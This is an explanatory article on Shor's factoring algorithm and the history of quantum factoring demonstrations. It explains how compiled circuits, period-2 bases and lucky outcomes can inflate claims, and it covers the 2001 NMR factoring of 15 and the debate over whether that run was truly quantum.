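# Factoring Demonstrations on Quantum Computers, 2001 to 2026, and How to Judge Claims That Code-Breaking Machines Are Near

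## What Shor's algorithm asks of a quantum computer

Shor's algorithm uses a quantum computer to find the prime factors of a whole number. The mathematician Peter Shor, then at AT&T, presented it in 1994, when nobody knew how to build such a machine. It is famous because it could break RSA, an encryption system widely used on the internet. An RSA user multiplies two large secret primes and publishes the product. Anyone who can factor the product can read the user's messages and forge the user's signature. In RSA-2048, the usual version, the product has 2,048 binary digits, or up to 617 decimal digits, as Farkas notes in *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days* (2026).

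Recovering the primes from their product is much harder than multiplying them. The fastest published method for ordinary ("classical") computers is the number field sieve. Its running time on a number N grows roughly as exp(c (log N)^(1/3) (log log N)^(2/3)), where c is a constant, so factoring a 617-digit number would take far too long to be practical. Shor's *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* gives a method whose work grows only as a power of the number's length. With schoolbook multiplication, a number twice as long takes about eight times the work.

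### Qubits, gates and measurement

A bit is either 0 or 1, while a qubit, its quantum counterpart, can be in a superposition of the two. The superposition has two amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. You can picture each amplitude as an arrow with a length and a direction. A group of n qubits has one amplitude for each of the 2^n possible strings of n bits, so three qubits have eight amplitudes.

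Measuring the qubits returns only one string, not the amplitudes, and destroys the superposition, so a measurement at the wrong moment ruins the run. The probability of getting a particular string is the squared length of its arrow. A quantum computer has an advantage over an ordinary computer with a random number generator because arrows that point in opposite directions cancel, and a good quantum algorithm makes the arrows for useless answers cancel.

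A gate is an operation that changes the amplitudes of one or a few qubits, and a circuit is a sequence of gates. Single-qubit gates, together with one two-qubit gate that flips a qubit if another is 1, are enough to build any quantum computation. Gates that can link the states of two or more qubits are called entangling gates, and they are usually the most error-prone steps of a circuit. Arithmetic relies heavily on the Toffoli gate, which flips one qubit if two others are both 1. The quantum-computing researcher Craig Gidney, in *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?* (2025), counts each Toffoli gate as six two-qubit gates. Quantum gates are reversible, which means the input can always be worked out from the output. A quantum computer therefore cannot simply overwrite a number it has finished with, so its arithmetic is more laborious than an ordinary chip's.

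### From factoring to finding a period

The algorithm does not look for factors directly. It takes a number a, the base, and considers the remainders that the powers of a leave on division by N, written a^x mod N. If a and N have no common factor, these remainders eventually return to 1 and then repeat. The smallest r above zero for which a^r mod N = 1 is the period, also called the order, and knowing it is usually enough to split N. Beauregard, in *Circuit for Shor's algorithm using 2n+3 qubits*, sets out the whole procedure, which in slightly condensed form is this:

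1. Classical: check that N is neither even nor a power of a single prime. Quick methods exist for those cases.
2. Classical: pick a random base a between 1 and N and compute gcd(a, N), the greatest common divisor. If it is more than 1, it is a factor, and the job is done.
3. Quantum: find the period r of a modulo N.
4. Classical: if r is even, compute gcd(a^(r/2) − 1, N) and gcd(a^(r/2) + 1, N). If r is odd, or if neither result is a factor other than 1 and N, go back to step 2 with a new base.

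Only step 3 needs a quantum computer. Euclid's ancient algorithm finds greatest common divisors quickly, even for numbers of RSA size.

Step 4 uses school algebra. Since a^r leaves remainder 1, a^r − 1 is a multiple of N, and it splits into (a^(r/2) − 1) × (a^(r/2) + 1). If N divides neither bracket, each bracket must contain some of N's prime factors and lack others, and taking the greatest common divisor of a bracket and N extracts the ones it contains. N cannot divide the bracket with the minus sign, because r/2 would then have been a shorter period. It can divide the one with the plus sign, and then the base is useless, as it is when r is odd. Shor showed that for a product of two different odd primes, a random base avoids both failures at least half the time. The proof considers the period of a modulo each prime. A base fails only if the highest power of 2 dividing the period is the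 same for both primes, and for either prime, no particular power is the highest for more than half of the bases.

For N = 15 and a = 7, the powers of 7 leave remainders 1, 7, 4, 13 and then 1 again, so the period r is 4. Half of r is 2, and 7^2 = 49, whose neighbours are 48 and 50. The greatest common divisor of 48 and 15 is 3, and that of 50 and 15 is 5. A run on the same number can fail with a different base. Base 14 has period 2, but 14 + 1 is 15 itself, so step 4 returns only 1 and 15. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues use N = 77 in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) to show a failure caused by an odd period. The powers of 15 leave remainders 15, 71, 64, 36 and 1, so the period is 5 and the user has to draw another base. Base 18 has period 30 and gives the factors 7 and 11.

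The method is deceptively easy for a small number such as 15. Of the thirteen possible bases from 2 to 14, six (3, 5, 6, 9, 10 and 12) share a factor with 15, so nearly half of all random choices give a factor at step 2, without a quantum computer. Of the other seven, only 14 fails, and all seven have periods of 2 or 4, which anyone can find by hand. With an RSA number, the chance of finding a factor at step 2 is negligible. *The true cost of factoring* (Paviglianiti, Seclì and colleagues, 2026) points out that short periods are extremely rare for large N, and that most bases have periods of about the size of N. Finding such a period by listing the powers until they repeat is hopeless.

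### How the quantum step exposes the period

The quantum circuit uses two groups of qubits, called registers. The period register holds the exponent x, and the work register holds a^x mod N, which takes n qubits if N is n bits long. *Experimental realization of Shor's quantum factoring algorithm using nuclear magnetic resonance*, in which Vandersypen, Steffen and colleagues reported the first factoring of 15 in 2001, describes the steps. After setting both registers to their starting values, the circuit puts the period register into an equal superposition of every exponent it can hold. It then computes a^x mod N in the work register, applies the quantum Fourier transform to the period register, and measures that register.

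With a period register of three qubits, and again N = 15 and a = 7, the machine after the computation of the powers is in an equal superposition of these eight pairs:

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7^x mod 15 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 13 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 13 |

In a sense the computer has worked out all eight values at once, but this alone is not useful, as Monz, Nigg and colleagues stress in *Realization of a scalable Shor algorithm* (2015). Measuring now would return one pair at random, such as x = 5 with remainder 7, which an ordinary computer could have found with one calculation.

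The quantum Fourier transform turns the repetition into a pattern in the measured outcomes. It turns each exponent x into a superposition of all the outcomes y from 0 to 7, with arrows of equal length, and points the arrow for outcome y at an angle of xy/8 of a full circle. Exponents 1 and 5, which share the remainder 7, are four apart, so their arrows for outcome y differ by 4y/8, or y/2, of a full circle. The arrows therefore line up when y is even and cancel when y is odd, because they then point in opposite directions. The same happens for the pairs 0 and 4, 2 and 6, and 3 and 7, which are also four apart. An ideal machine therefore returns only 0, 2, 4 and 6, each equally often.

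In general the likely outcomes lie at or near multiples of 2^k/r, where k is the number of qubits in the period register. Dividing the outcome by 2^k gives a fraction c/r with c random, and a classical computer reads the period off the denominator:

| Outcome | Outcome ÷ 8 | Period it suggests | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | no |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | yes |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2 | no |
| 6 | 3/4 | 4 | yes |

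So even a flawless machine gives the period directly in only half of its runs. The outcome 4 suggests a period of 2 because 2/4 reduces to 1/2. This does little harm, since a classical computer can immediately test any candidate. Dividing 7^2 by 15 leaves a remainder of 4 rather than 1, so 2 is not the period. Shor also recommended trying small multiples of a failed candidate, and doubling 2 gives the correct period, 4. With 15, even the wrong period happens to produce a factor, because half of 2 is 1, and 7^1 − 1 = 6 shares the factor 3 with 15. A correct factor of a tiny number is therefore weak evidence that the quantum step worked. For base 11, which has period 2, a flawless machine would produce only the outcomes 0 and 4, and 4 gives the correct period.

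The peaks fall exactly on whole numbers in this example because 4 divides 8, but usually they do not. Shor's own illustration uses an eight-qubit period register and a period of 10, which arises for base 5 and N = 33, so the peaks lie near multiples of 25.6. If the measurement returns 179, then 179/256 is about 0.699, and the continued fraction method, a classical procedure for finding simple fractions close to a given number, yields 7/10. To guarantee that only one fraction with a denominator below N fits, 2^k must be at least N^2, which takes about 2n qubits. This rule gives eight qubits for 15, but three are enough because the periods of 15 are so short.

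### The multiplications carry the cost

The circuit computes a^x mod N for every exponent x at once by using the binary digits of x. The exponent 5, for instance, is 101 in binary, so a^5 is a^4 times a^1. The circuit goes through the period register one qubit at a time. If the qubit is 1, the circuit multiplies the work register by a fixed constant and keeps the remainder after division by N; otherwise it leaves the work register unchanged. The constants are a, a^2, a^4, a^8 and so on, all modulo N, and a classical computer calculates them in advance by repeated squaring. A chain of 2n controlled modular multiplications thus covers all 2^(2n) exponents.

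Shor built each of these multiplications from additions. To multiply by c, the circuit adds the matching multiple of c, modulo N, for each binary digit that is 1 in the work register. This leaves the old number beside the new one. A quantum computer cannot simply erase the old number, so the circuit needs another round of additions, based on the inverse of c, to return it to zero. Leaving it there would waste space and disturb the cancellations on which the Fourier step depends. In Beauregard's version, each multiplication takes 2n modular additions and the whole chain takes 4n^2, which is 64 for a four-bit number such as 15 and almost 17 million for a 2,048-bit one.

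The Fourier transform, by contrast, needs roughly k^2/2 gates for k qubits. Gidney calls this number irrelevant compared with the number of gates needed for the multiplications, so a demonstration without the multiplications omits nearly all of the work.

Factoring 15 lets experimenters legitimately leave out much of the circuit. For base 7, the eight constants are 7, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and multiplying by 1 changes nothing, so those six steps can be omitted. Some groups went further and shortened their circuits using facts about the answer, such as the period. Smolin, Smith and Vargo objected to this practice, known as compiling, in *Pretending to factor large numbers on a quantum computer* (2013).

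### Qubit recycling

With 2n qubits in the period register and n in the work register, the textbook circuit needs about 3n qubits, or twelve for the number 15. Most of the saving since then comes from qubit recycling, which uses one physical qubit in place of the whole period register. This is possible because each qubit in that register controls one multiplication, goes through its part of the Fourier transform, and is then only measured. Griffiths and Niu, in *Semiclassical Fourier Transform for Quantum Computation* (1996), showed how to carry out the transform one qubit at a time, with each measured result setting the rotations on the qubits still to come. Parker and Plenio, in *Efficient factorization with a single pure qubit and logN mixed qubits*, describe the resulting loop, in which the control qubit is put into an equal superposition, controls one multiplication, is rotated by an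 angle that depends on the earlier results, and is then measured and reset for the next multiplication.

The loop takes the constants in reverse order, which for N = 15, a = 7 and three rounds is 1, 4, 7. Multiplying by 1 changes nothing, so the first round always gives 0 on an ideal machine. The other two rounds each give 0 or 1 with equal probability. The results, read from the last round to the first, are 000, 010, 100 or 110, which are again the numbers 0, 2, 4 and 6 in binary.

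Recycling cuts the count from about 3n qubits to n + 1, so factoring 15 takes five qubits instead of twelve. Beauregard notes that n + 1 is enough only if the hardware can perform a whole controlled multiplication as one operation. With elementary gates, the arithmetic needs scratch space, and his circuit uses 2n + 3 qubits, or eleven for 15. A low qubit count is also a poor measure of how hard a run was, because recycling doesn't remove any of the multiplications. The work register must stay coherent through all of them, one after another, and the hardware must be able to measure and reset one qubit mid-run without disturbing the others.

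### Physical and logical qubits

These counts assume qubits that make no mistakes. A physical qubit is a single piece of hardware, such as one trapped ion or one small superconducting circuit. Errors occur at some natural rate and can flip it between 0 and 1 or change the relative direction of its two arrows. Error correction spreads the state of one qubit, called a logical qubit, over many physical qubits and repeatedly checks them for signs of error without measuring the protected state. Gidney reckons that this redundancy could easily multiply the number of qubits by a hundred. Fault tolerance means computing on logical qubits while correcting errors faster than they build up. It is unnecessary for factoring very small numbers but essential for numbers of cryptographic size. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that factoring those requires billions of logical operations without an error,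 while a machine without error correction can execute only thousands of operations.

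## How to tell whether a run really factored its number

When a laboratory reports that its quantum computer factored 35 into 5 and 7, anyone can check the factors by multiplying them, but that doesn't show how much the quantum computer contributed to finding them. Four questions help determine this. Readers can usually answer the first three from the description of the circuit, but they need the measured data and the software that processed them to answer the fourth.

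1. Did the experimenters choose the base without knowing its period?
2. Did the circuit carry out the modular multiplications, or did it contain a shortcut that presupposes the answer?
3. How long was the period?
4. Would random numbers have produced the factors just as quickly?

### A base with period 2 for every number

The question about the base matters because of a trick that Smolin and two colleagues at IBM published in 2013. They found that every product of two different odd primes has a base with a period of only 2, and that this base leaves the quantum computer almost nothing to do. They had wanted to understand why demonstrations were using fewer and fewer qubits even as the number being factored rose from 15 to 21, according to *Simple circuit "factors" arbitrarily large numbers*, a blog report on Smolin's talk about the work.

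A base a has period 2 if a^2 leaves remainder 1 on division by N. For this, a^2 must leave remainder 1 on division by each of the two primes. So a itself must leave either 1 or −1 for each prime, where −1 means one less than the prime. Two primes with two options each give four numbers, which for N = 35 are these:

| Remainder on division by 5 | Remainder on division by 7 | Number below 35 |
|---|---|---|
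| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 34 |
| 1 | −1 | 6 |
| −1 | 1 | 29 |

The numbers 1 and 34 don't work as bases, the latter because 34 + 1 is 35 itself. The two numbers with mixed signs, 6 and 29, do work. The square of 6 is 36, which is 35 + 1, so the period is 2. Half the period is 1, so the factors are the numbers on either side of 6 to the first power, which are 5 and 7.

You can find the base 6 without trial and error if you know the primes 5 and 7. The smallest multiple of 7 that leaves remainder 1 on division by 5 is 21, the smallest multiple of 5 that leaves remainder 1 on division by 7 is 15, and their difference is 6. Euclid's algorithm makes this quick even for very large primes. Without the primes, finding such a base a is no easier than factoring N, because computing gcd(a − 1, N) then gives a factor at once. A random draw has almost no chance of finding one when N is large, because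 each N has exactly two useful bases with period 2, whatever its size. If a paper on a large N uses one of them, its authors almost certainly knew the factors.

With base 6, the remainders of the powers alternate between 1 and 6, so the work register holds only two values and needs only one qubit. The remainder depends only on the last binary digit of the exponent, so the period register also shrinks to one qubit. The chain of multiplications becomes a single controlled-NOT, the gate that flips one qubit if another is 1, and the Fourier transform becomes a single-qubit gate. Exponents 0 and 1 go with different remainders, so no arrows cancel, and the measurement returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. A result of 1 stands for the fraction 1/2, which gives the period 2 and then the factors. If the result is 0, the user has to try again.

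The number 35 appears nowhere in this circuit. The same two qubits and gates would serve for any other N, and their output is as random as a fair coin toss. Smolin and colleagues therefore tossed coins instead of using a quantum computer. They "factored" 15 with ten tosses, then used twenty tosses each for RSA-768, a 768-bit challenge number whose factors were already public, and N-20000, a number of their own.

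N-20000 has 20,000 bits, or about 6,000 decimal digits, though Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025), in *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer*, call it a 20,000-digit number. Smolin and colleagues say a full circuit for it would need 30,002 qubits, which matches their formula of 2 + 1.5n qubits for an n-bit number if n is 20,000. A number with 20,000 decimal digits would need nearly 100,000 qubits.

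On 1 April 2020, Gidney used the trick on real hardware, running the two-qubit circuit on a number with 6,021 decimal digits. He ran it once, got a 1, and printed both factors in *Factoring the largest number ever with a quantum computer* (Gidney, 2020). It was a joke, but he added a note three days later because several people on Twitter had believed it.

### Shortcuts that contain the answer

Smolin and colleagues have no objection to software that helps to design a quantum circuit. They object to software that knows the answer, and they thought that every factoring experiment up to 2013 had benefited from such knowledge to some degree. The degree varies a good deal. Lanyon, Weinhold and colleagues (2007), in *Experimental demonstration of Shor's algorithm with quantum entanglement*, describe several stages of compiling for N = 15 and base 2, whose powers leave remainders 1, 2, 4 and 8.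 They put a general-purpose circuit for an n-bit number at 72n^3 gates, which for 15 means 4,608 gates on 21 qubits. The compiling then goes as follows:

- Drop the multiplications by 1.
- Simplify the remaining gates, using the fact that the work register always starts at 1.
- Store the exponent of each power instead of the power itself, so that 1, 2, 4 and 8 become 0, 1, 2 and 3.

After this the work register has two qubits instead of four, and the arithmetic consists of two controlled-NOT gates.

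Storing the exponents is the step that presupposes the answer. The work register now holds the remainder when x is divided by 4, and 4 is the period. The two gates copy the last two binary digits of x without multiplying anything. Nobody could justify using them without already knowing the period, which the measurement is supposed to reveal.

Dropping the multiplications by 1 is harder to judge. The classical computer calculates the constants in advance anyway, and the list reaches 1 only if the period is a power of 2, which is extremely rare for a large N. For 15, however, the list reveals the period. With base 7 it begins 7, 4, 1, so 7^4 leaves remainder 1 while 7^2 does not, and the period must be 4. Even a scrupulous experimenter who factors 15 therefore knows the period before running the quantum computer.

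Specialists therefore disagree about even the best runs. In *Large-Scale Simulation of Shor's Quantum Factoring Algorithm*, Willsch, Willsch and colleagues (2023) list published runs on 15, 21 and 35 that in their view did not oversimplify. In *The State of Factoring on Quantum Computers*, Willsch, Hanussek and colleagues (2024) are more cautious, conceding in a footnote that perhaps nobody would have found the circuits for these three numbers without knowing the answer. Gidney, who is stricter, accepts runs on 15 that did the multiplications but no run on 21 that he knows of, because "the multiplications are what make it factoring". His own circuit for 21, which performs them, has about 2,400 entangling gates. If a paper on 21 reports only a few dozen, its circuit has skipped the multiplications.

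The number of qubits can also flag a suspect run, though it is weaker evidence than the list of gates. In a talk in October 2025, Gutmann and Neuhaus suggested that a run with fewer than 2 + 1.5 log2 N qubits has probably used a compiled or otherwise modified circuit. For 15 the threshold is eight, and the 2001 run used seven. This rule can wrongly flag a genuine circuit that recycles qubits, which can factor an n-bit number with n + 1 qubits on suitable hardware. Willsch and Hanussek's group cite a newer design that needs fewer than n. The rule can also miss a compiled circuit that has spare qubits.

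### The length of the period

Smolin and colleagues proposed to judge a run by the length of the period it found instead of the size of the number. *Oversimplifying quantum factoring* (2013), the version of their argument that appeared in *Nature*, states that the difficulty of an experiment depends on the level of simplification the experimenters choose. Period length captures much of this. The work register has to keep as many different values apart as there are steps in the period, and the period register has to tell apart fractions with that denominator. The possible range for small numbers is narrow:

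| N | Useful bases with period 2 | Longest period of any base |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 and 11 | 4 |
| 21 | 8 and 13 | 6 |
| 35 | 6 and 29 | 12 |
| 77 | 34 and 43 | 30 |

A run can be measured by the length of the period it finds. A run on 35 with base 6 finds a period of 2, so it achieves less than a run on 15 with base 7, which finds a period of 4. Factoring RSA-768 with coin flips in place of a quantum computer scores 2, the same as factoring 15 that way, because both use a base with period 2.

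Periods that are powers of 2 deserve particular suspicion because coin tosses can reproduce their ideal outcomes. For N = 15 and base 7, those outcomes are 000, 010, 100 and 110, which is the same as two coin tosses followed by a 0. All of the periods for 15 are powers of 2, so coins can imitate a perfect run on it with any base. Larger powers of 2 follow the same pattern. A period of 1,024 gives ten coin tosses followed by zeros, and a compiled circuit can produce them with ten controlled-NOT gates that copy ten digits of the exponent. A long period is therefore impressive only if the experimenters did not know it beforehand and the circuit did the multiplications.

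### Would random output have done as well?

A run can pass all the earlier checks and still succeed by luck. A classical computer can test any proposed factor by division, so after a wrong measurement the experimenters can just try again. If the number is small, they will soon find a correct factor this way even if the quantum computer's output is random.

With N = 15 and base 7 again, a perfect quantum computer with three qubits in its period register returns 0, 2, 4 or 6 with equal probability. All of these except 0 lead to a factor, so it succeeds in three runs out of four. If an eight-sided die numbered from 0 to 7 replaces the quantum computer, rolls of 2, 4 and 6 still lead to a factor. Odd rolls represent 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, which give a candidate period of 8, twice the correct one. If the software also checks half of each candidate, it reaches 4 and finds the factors. The die then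 succeeds in seven rolls out of eight, more often than the perfect quantum computer.

Gidney used this effect in *Falling with Style*, a joke paper for the 2025 edition of Sigbovik, a conference for spoof research. The paper announced that he had factored all numbers up to 255 with a quantum computer. As he explains in *The predictable failure of the QDay Prize* (2026), the joke was that the method worked just as quickly with a random number generator in place of the quantum computer. *Code for 'Falling with Style'* (2025), released under his user name Strilanc, maps the lucky cases for 91 (7 × 13). Of the 89 bases from 2 to 90, 18 share a factor with 91 and need no quantum step. For other bases, certain measured values lead to a factor. A good quantum computer returns these values more often than chance would, but they are so common that random guesses soon hit them too.

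A serious claim failed the same comparison a year later. In April 2026 the company Project Eleven awarded a prize of one bitcoin to Giancarlo Lelli for breaking a 15-bit key on a publicly accessible quantum computer. The key was for elliptic-curve cryptography, a different system from RSA that a variant of Shor's algorithm can also attack. Project Eleven called the result the largest public demonstration of such an attack. A programmer, Yuval Adam, then replaced the calls to the quantum computer in Lelli's code with random numbers and could not tell the results apart. Gidney had declined to enter the competition in 2025 and had warned the organisers of this risk. When he read the winning code, he found nothing wrong with how the circuit was built, so an expert who had checked only the circuit would have passed the claim. The organisers accepted his criticism within a day or so.

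Even a perfect machine can find a factor by a different kind of luck, when its output doesn't meet the textbook conditions for success. Willsch, Willsch and their group simulated Shor's algorithm on a supercomputer, without using the factors, for more than 60,000 combinations of a base and a number N, with N as high as 549,755,813,701 (39 bits). On average, only 25% of the outputs met all the conditions, which include a correct and even period, but over 50% gave a factor. The first output solved 56% of the problems, although it gave the correct period in only 38% of them. In one case, one output in eight produced a factor even though the base was of the useless kind, for which N divides a^(r/2) + 1.

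Most of these "lucky" cases arise in the same way as the factor that outcome 4 gives for N = 15, where the measurement yields a fraction of the true period and that happens to be enough. They are not pure chance, because the output still carries information about the period. The simulations suggest that this kind of luck will persist for larger numbers, so even there a factor does not prove that the machine found the period. Cases in which an odd candidate happened to work mattered mainly for numbers up to about ten bits.

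In a 2024 paper, Willsch, Hanussek and their colleagues simulated noisy runs on 19-bit and 29-bit numbers, with random errors in the rotations of the Fourier step. With the textbook procedure, the success rate dropped towards zero once the typical error reached about 80% of the intended rotation. It levelled off well above zero when they counted lucky cases or used stronger classical post-processing. They note that for numbers this small, even more post-processing could bring success close to certainty, however large the errors.

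A fair comparison applies the same post-processing to random numbers as to the quantum data and counts how many attempts each needs. The advantage of a working quantum computer grows rapidly with N. The ideal output has fewer than N peaks, while a full-length period register has at least N^2 possible outcomes, so fewer than one outcome in N is the closest to a peak. Random numbers can still hit one of these outcomes within a modest number of attempts when N is 15, but they have almost no chance at cryptographic sizes.

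### Rules for future claims

Gutmann and Neuhaus end their satire on factoring records with serious rules for anyone who claims a new one. An outsider picks two random primes of 64 or 128 bits each, gives the experimenters the product and discards the primes. The primes must be far apart, and their binary digits must be 0s and 1s in equal proportion and random order. The experimenters must factor ten such products, and they may not use an ordinary computer to turn the number into a different problem.

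The rules guard well against the tricks described so far. Nobody can construct a period-2 base without knowing the primes, and rolling dice has no realistic chance of factoring a 128-bit product. The random digits and the distance between the primes rule out numbers with a built-in weakness, and requiring ten successes rules out a fluke.

In its shortest form, the ban on classical preprocessing would also forbid calculating the multiplication constants in advance, so the narrower wording about a different problem is the sensible one. Keeping the primes secret also offers less protection than it seems to. Gutmann and Neuhaus point out that a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, can factor products of this size. A dishonest team could do that first and then build a two-qubit circuit, so somebody independent would still have to inspect the circuit.

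The larger problem is that only a fault-tolerant machine could pass. For a 128-bit product, Beauregard's circuit needs 65,536 modular additions. Each addition involves all 128 bits, so even at one gate per bit the total exceeds eight million gates. Gidney estimates that the typical error rate fell from around 10% in 1996 to around 0.1% in 2026, or about one error per thousand gates. A laboratory could have made that entire hundredfold improvement without recovering a single factor under these rules. A pass would be very strong evidence that large-scale factoring works, but until a machine passes, the test gives little indication of how far the hardware has come.

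In 2023, Willsch and colleagues set a nearer target. They challenged builders of quantum computers to factor, without using the answer, a number larger than the 39-bit one in their simulation that is the product of two different primes of equal length. In the 2024 paper, however, they wrote that a machine without error correction could conceivably meet this challenge through lucky outcomes and post-processing. Anyone claiming to have met it would therefore also need to compare the machine's results with those from random output.

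### What compiled runs do test

Many of the experimenters never claimed to be close to breaking codes. Lanyon and colleagues wrote in 2007 that compiled circuits do not directly imply scalability. They defended these circuits as a way to test processes that a full version will also need, above all using a series of gates to entangle qubits, which links their quantum states. A circuit of 4,608 gates was far out of reach at the time, so the realistic alternative was not to test these processes at all. Skosana and Tame likewise presented their compiled run on five qubits as a proof of concept in *Demonstration of Shor's factoring algorithm for N=21 on IBM quantum processors* (2021), and they checked that the control and work registers were entangled.

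The critics accept most of this. Smolin and colleagues describe the experiments they criticise as tiny but important steps, and suggest treating them as technology demonstrations. Gutmann and Neuhaus said in their 2025 talk that the runs on 15, 21 and 35 "get a pass" because they were proofs of concept. The dispute is mainly about the word "factoring" and how journalists and investors interpret it.

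If a compiled run is a test of control over qubits, though, the factors are the least informative part of the result. Lanyon and colleagues report a 99.7% success rate for their algorithm with period 4, but they estimated the circuit's fidelity, a measure of how closely its gates matched ideal ones, at only about 80%. Faulty gates hardly showed in the output because the ideal output was random, as noise is. The team had to measure the joint state of both registers to establish that the qubits were entangled.

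*Computing prime factors with a Josephson phase qubit quantum processor* (Lucero, Barends and colleagues, 2012) reports a control experiment. The team's run on 15 used a base with period 2 and succeeded 48% of the time, about as often as a coin flip would. They then ran the circuit without its entangling gates. In theory the measured qubit should now always return 0, and the state they measured matched this prediction with a fidelity of 83%. The random output had therefore depended on the entangling gates. Noise from those gates could have had the same effect, but the team had also paused the circuit halfway and measured three qubits together. The fidelity with the intended entangled state was 59%, and anything above 50% proves entanglement among all three.

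## The runs from 2001 to 2012: fifteen, then twenty-one

### Seven nuclei in a molecule

The first run of Shor's algorithm took place in a sealed glass tube of liquid. Vandersypen and colleagues at IBM's Almaden laboratory and Stanford University used nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which chemists normally use to identify molecules. Some atomic nuclei behave like tiny magnets and can point with or against a strong magnetic field. These two directions were the 0 and 1 of each qubit. A radio pulse tuned to one nucleus turns it and has little effect on the others. Nuclei in the same molecule also influence each other slightly, so a pause of the right length between pulses works as a two-qubit gate.

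The team made a molecule for the experiment, an iron compound whose five fluorine and two carbon nuclei served as qubits. Four qubits formed the work register, just enough to hold remainders below 15, and three formed the period register. Two period qubits would have been enough for the short periods that occur when factoring 15, but a third allowed other results and so made the test stricter.

The team ran the algorithm with base 11, which they called the easy case because its period is 2, and with base 7, the difficult case, which has period 4. They knew both periods beforehand. In his doctoral thesis, *Experimental Quantum Computation with Nuclear Spins in Liquid Solution*, Vandersypen (2001) lists the period of every usable base for 15 and notes that Shor's algorithm does not need this information.

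The work register starts at 1, or 0001 in binary. Multiplying by 11 gives 1011, so if the last digit of the exponent is 1, the circuit must flip two digits of the work register. Two controlled-NOT gates do this and complete the arithmetic for base 11. Base 7 also starts with two controlled-NOTs, which turn 0001 into 0111, but it needs another multiplication, by 7^2, which equals 4 modulo 15. Multiplying a four-digit binary number by 4 modulo 15 moves every digit two places to the left, and digits that fall off the left end return on the right. This takes two swaps of three gates each.

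The team then shortened this eight-gate circuit. They removed one gate that never acted because its control qubit was always 0, and replaced another that always acted with a plain flip. They removed two more that changed only the work register, which they didn't plan to measure, and found quicker versions of another two. Most of these savings came from knowing that the work register could hold only 1 or 7 at that point. Tracking the possible values is legitimate, but it soon becomes impractical when factoring a large number, because the list doubles with every multiplication.

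Even after these cuts, the run with base 7 needed about 300 radio pulses. The preparation lasted about 200 milliseconds, the arithmetic about 400 and the Fourier transform about 120, for a total of up to 720 milliseconds. The relative direction of a nucleus's two arrows lasted 1.3 to 2.5 seconds, depending on the nucleus, so the run used a large part of the available time.

### Averages in place of outcomes

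NMR detects the combined signal of a whole sample, in which every molecule runs the same program. It can't control or read a single molecule. Vandersypen estimates in his thesis that about 10^18 molecules contributed to the signal in a five-qubit experiment that preceded the factoring run.

Another difficulty is that the algorithm needs every qubit to start in a known state, but at room temperature, heat leaves almost as many nuclei pointing against the field as with it. The excess is only about 2 in 100,000, according to *Local Realistic Model for the Dynamics of Bulk-Ensemble NMR Information Processing* (Menicucci and Caves, 2001). The team imitated the required state by running the experiment 36 times with different preparations and adding up the signals. They chose the preparations so that the contributions of unwanted starting states cancelled, leaving a weak signal that looked as if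 it came from correctly prepared molecules. Physicists call the imitated state a pseudo-pure state.

A single ideal quantum computer would have returned one outcome per run, such as 2 or 6. The NMR machine instead gave the average value of each output qubit over the sample. For base 11, two of the three qubits were 0 and the other was evenly split between 0 and 1. The outcomes were therefore a mixture of 000 and 100 (0 and 4 in decimal). A spacing of 4 means a period of 8/4 = 2. For base 7, one qubit was 0 and two were evenly split, so the outcomes were 0, 2, 4 and 6, which gives a period of 8/2 = 4.

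This way of reading the answer works only for very short periods. When the period r is long, the fractions c/r average close to one half whatever r is, and the averages of the separate qubits give little more information. Vandersypen and colleagues noted that for larger numbers the quantum computer itself would have to carry out the continued fraction step, which requires additional qubits.

The measured signals deviated visibly from the ideal ones, especially for base 7. The team wanted to know whether the cause was decoherence, the gradual loss of a quantum state to its surroundings. A full description of seven interacting nuclei has almost 4^7 × 4^7 parameters, or about 268 million, and depends on properties of the molecule that nobody had measured. The team therefore assumed that each nucleus decays independently, at one rate for returning to thermal equilibrium and another for losing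 the relative direction of its arrows. They had measured both rates for all seven nuclei, so the model had no parameters left to adjust to fit the result.

The model was crude, since it treated several simultaneous processes as consecutive and ignored imperfections in the pulses, but it reproduced the large deviations well. The team concluded that decoherence was, for the first time in an NMR computing experiment, the main source of error, and that their control over the nuclei was very good. Simulating the complete pulse sequence, with all 36 preparations, took the team a few minutes on a four-processor IBM workstation, so the calculation was well within a classical computer's reach.

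### Was it quantum computing?

Doubts about NMR computing predate the factoring run. They concern entanglement, which many physicists regard as the source of a quantum computer's power and which is easily lost in a noisy sample. Laflamme, Cory and colleagues, in *NMR Quantum Information Processing and Entanglement*, give a simple example with two qubits. An equal mixture of the four standard fully entangled states gives the same results, under every possible measurement, as an equal mixture of the ordinary states 00, 01, 10 and 11, so it contains no entanglement. If more of one entangled state is added, the mixture remains unentangled until the excess reaches one third.

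Braunstein, Caves and colleagues (1998), in *Separability of very noisy mixed states and implications for NMR quantum computing*, proved that N qubits cannot be entangled if the useful part of their state is at most 1/(1 + 2^(2N−1)) of the whole. For seven qubits this limit is 1/8,193. In an NMR sample the useful part is the original excess, about 2 in 100,000, multiplied by N/2^N, which for seven qubits is roughly one part in a million. The useful part in the 2001 run was therefore more than a hundred times smaller than the limit, so the qubits were not entangled at any stage, as Vandersypen and colleagues acknowledged in their paper.

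Braunstein and colleagues suggested calling such experiments simulations of quantum computations instead of true quantum computations, though they stressed that they had not proved this. The states are unentangled, and in that sense classical, but the pulses that transform them might still do something a classical system cannot do efficiently.

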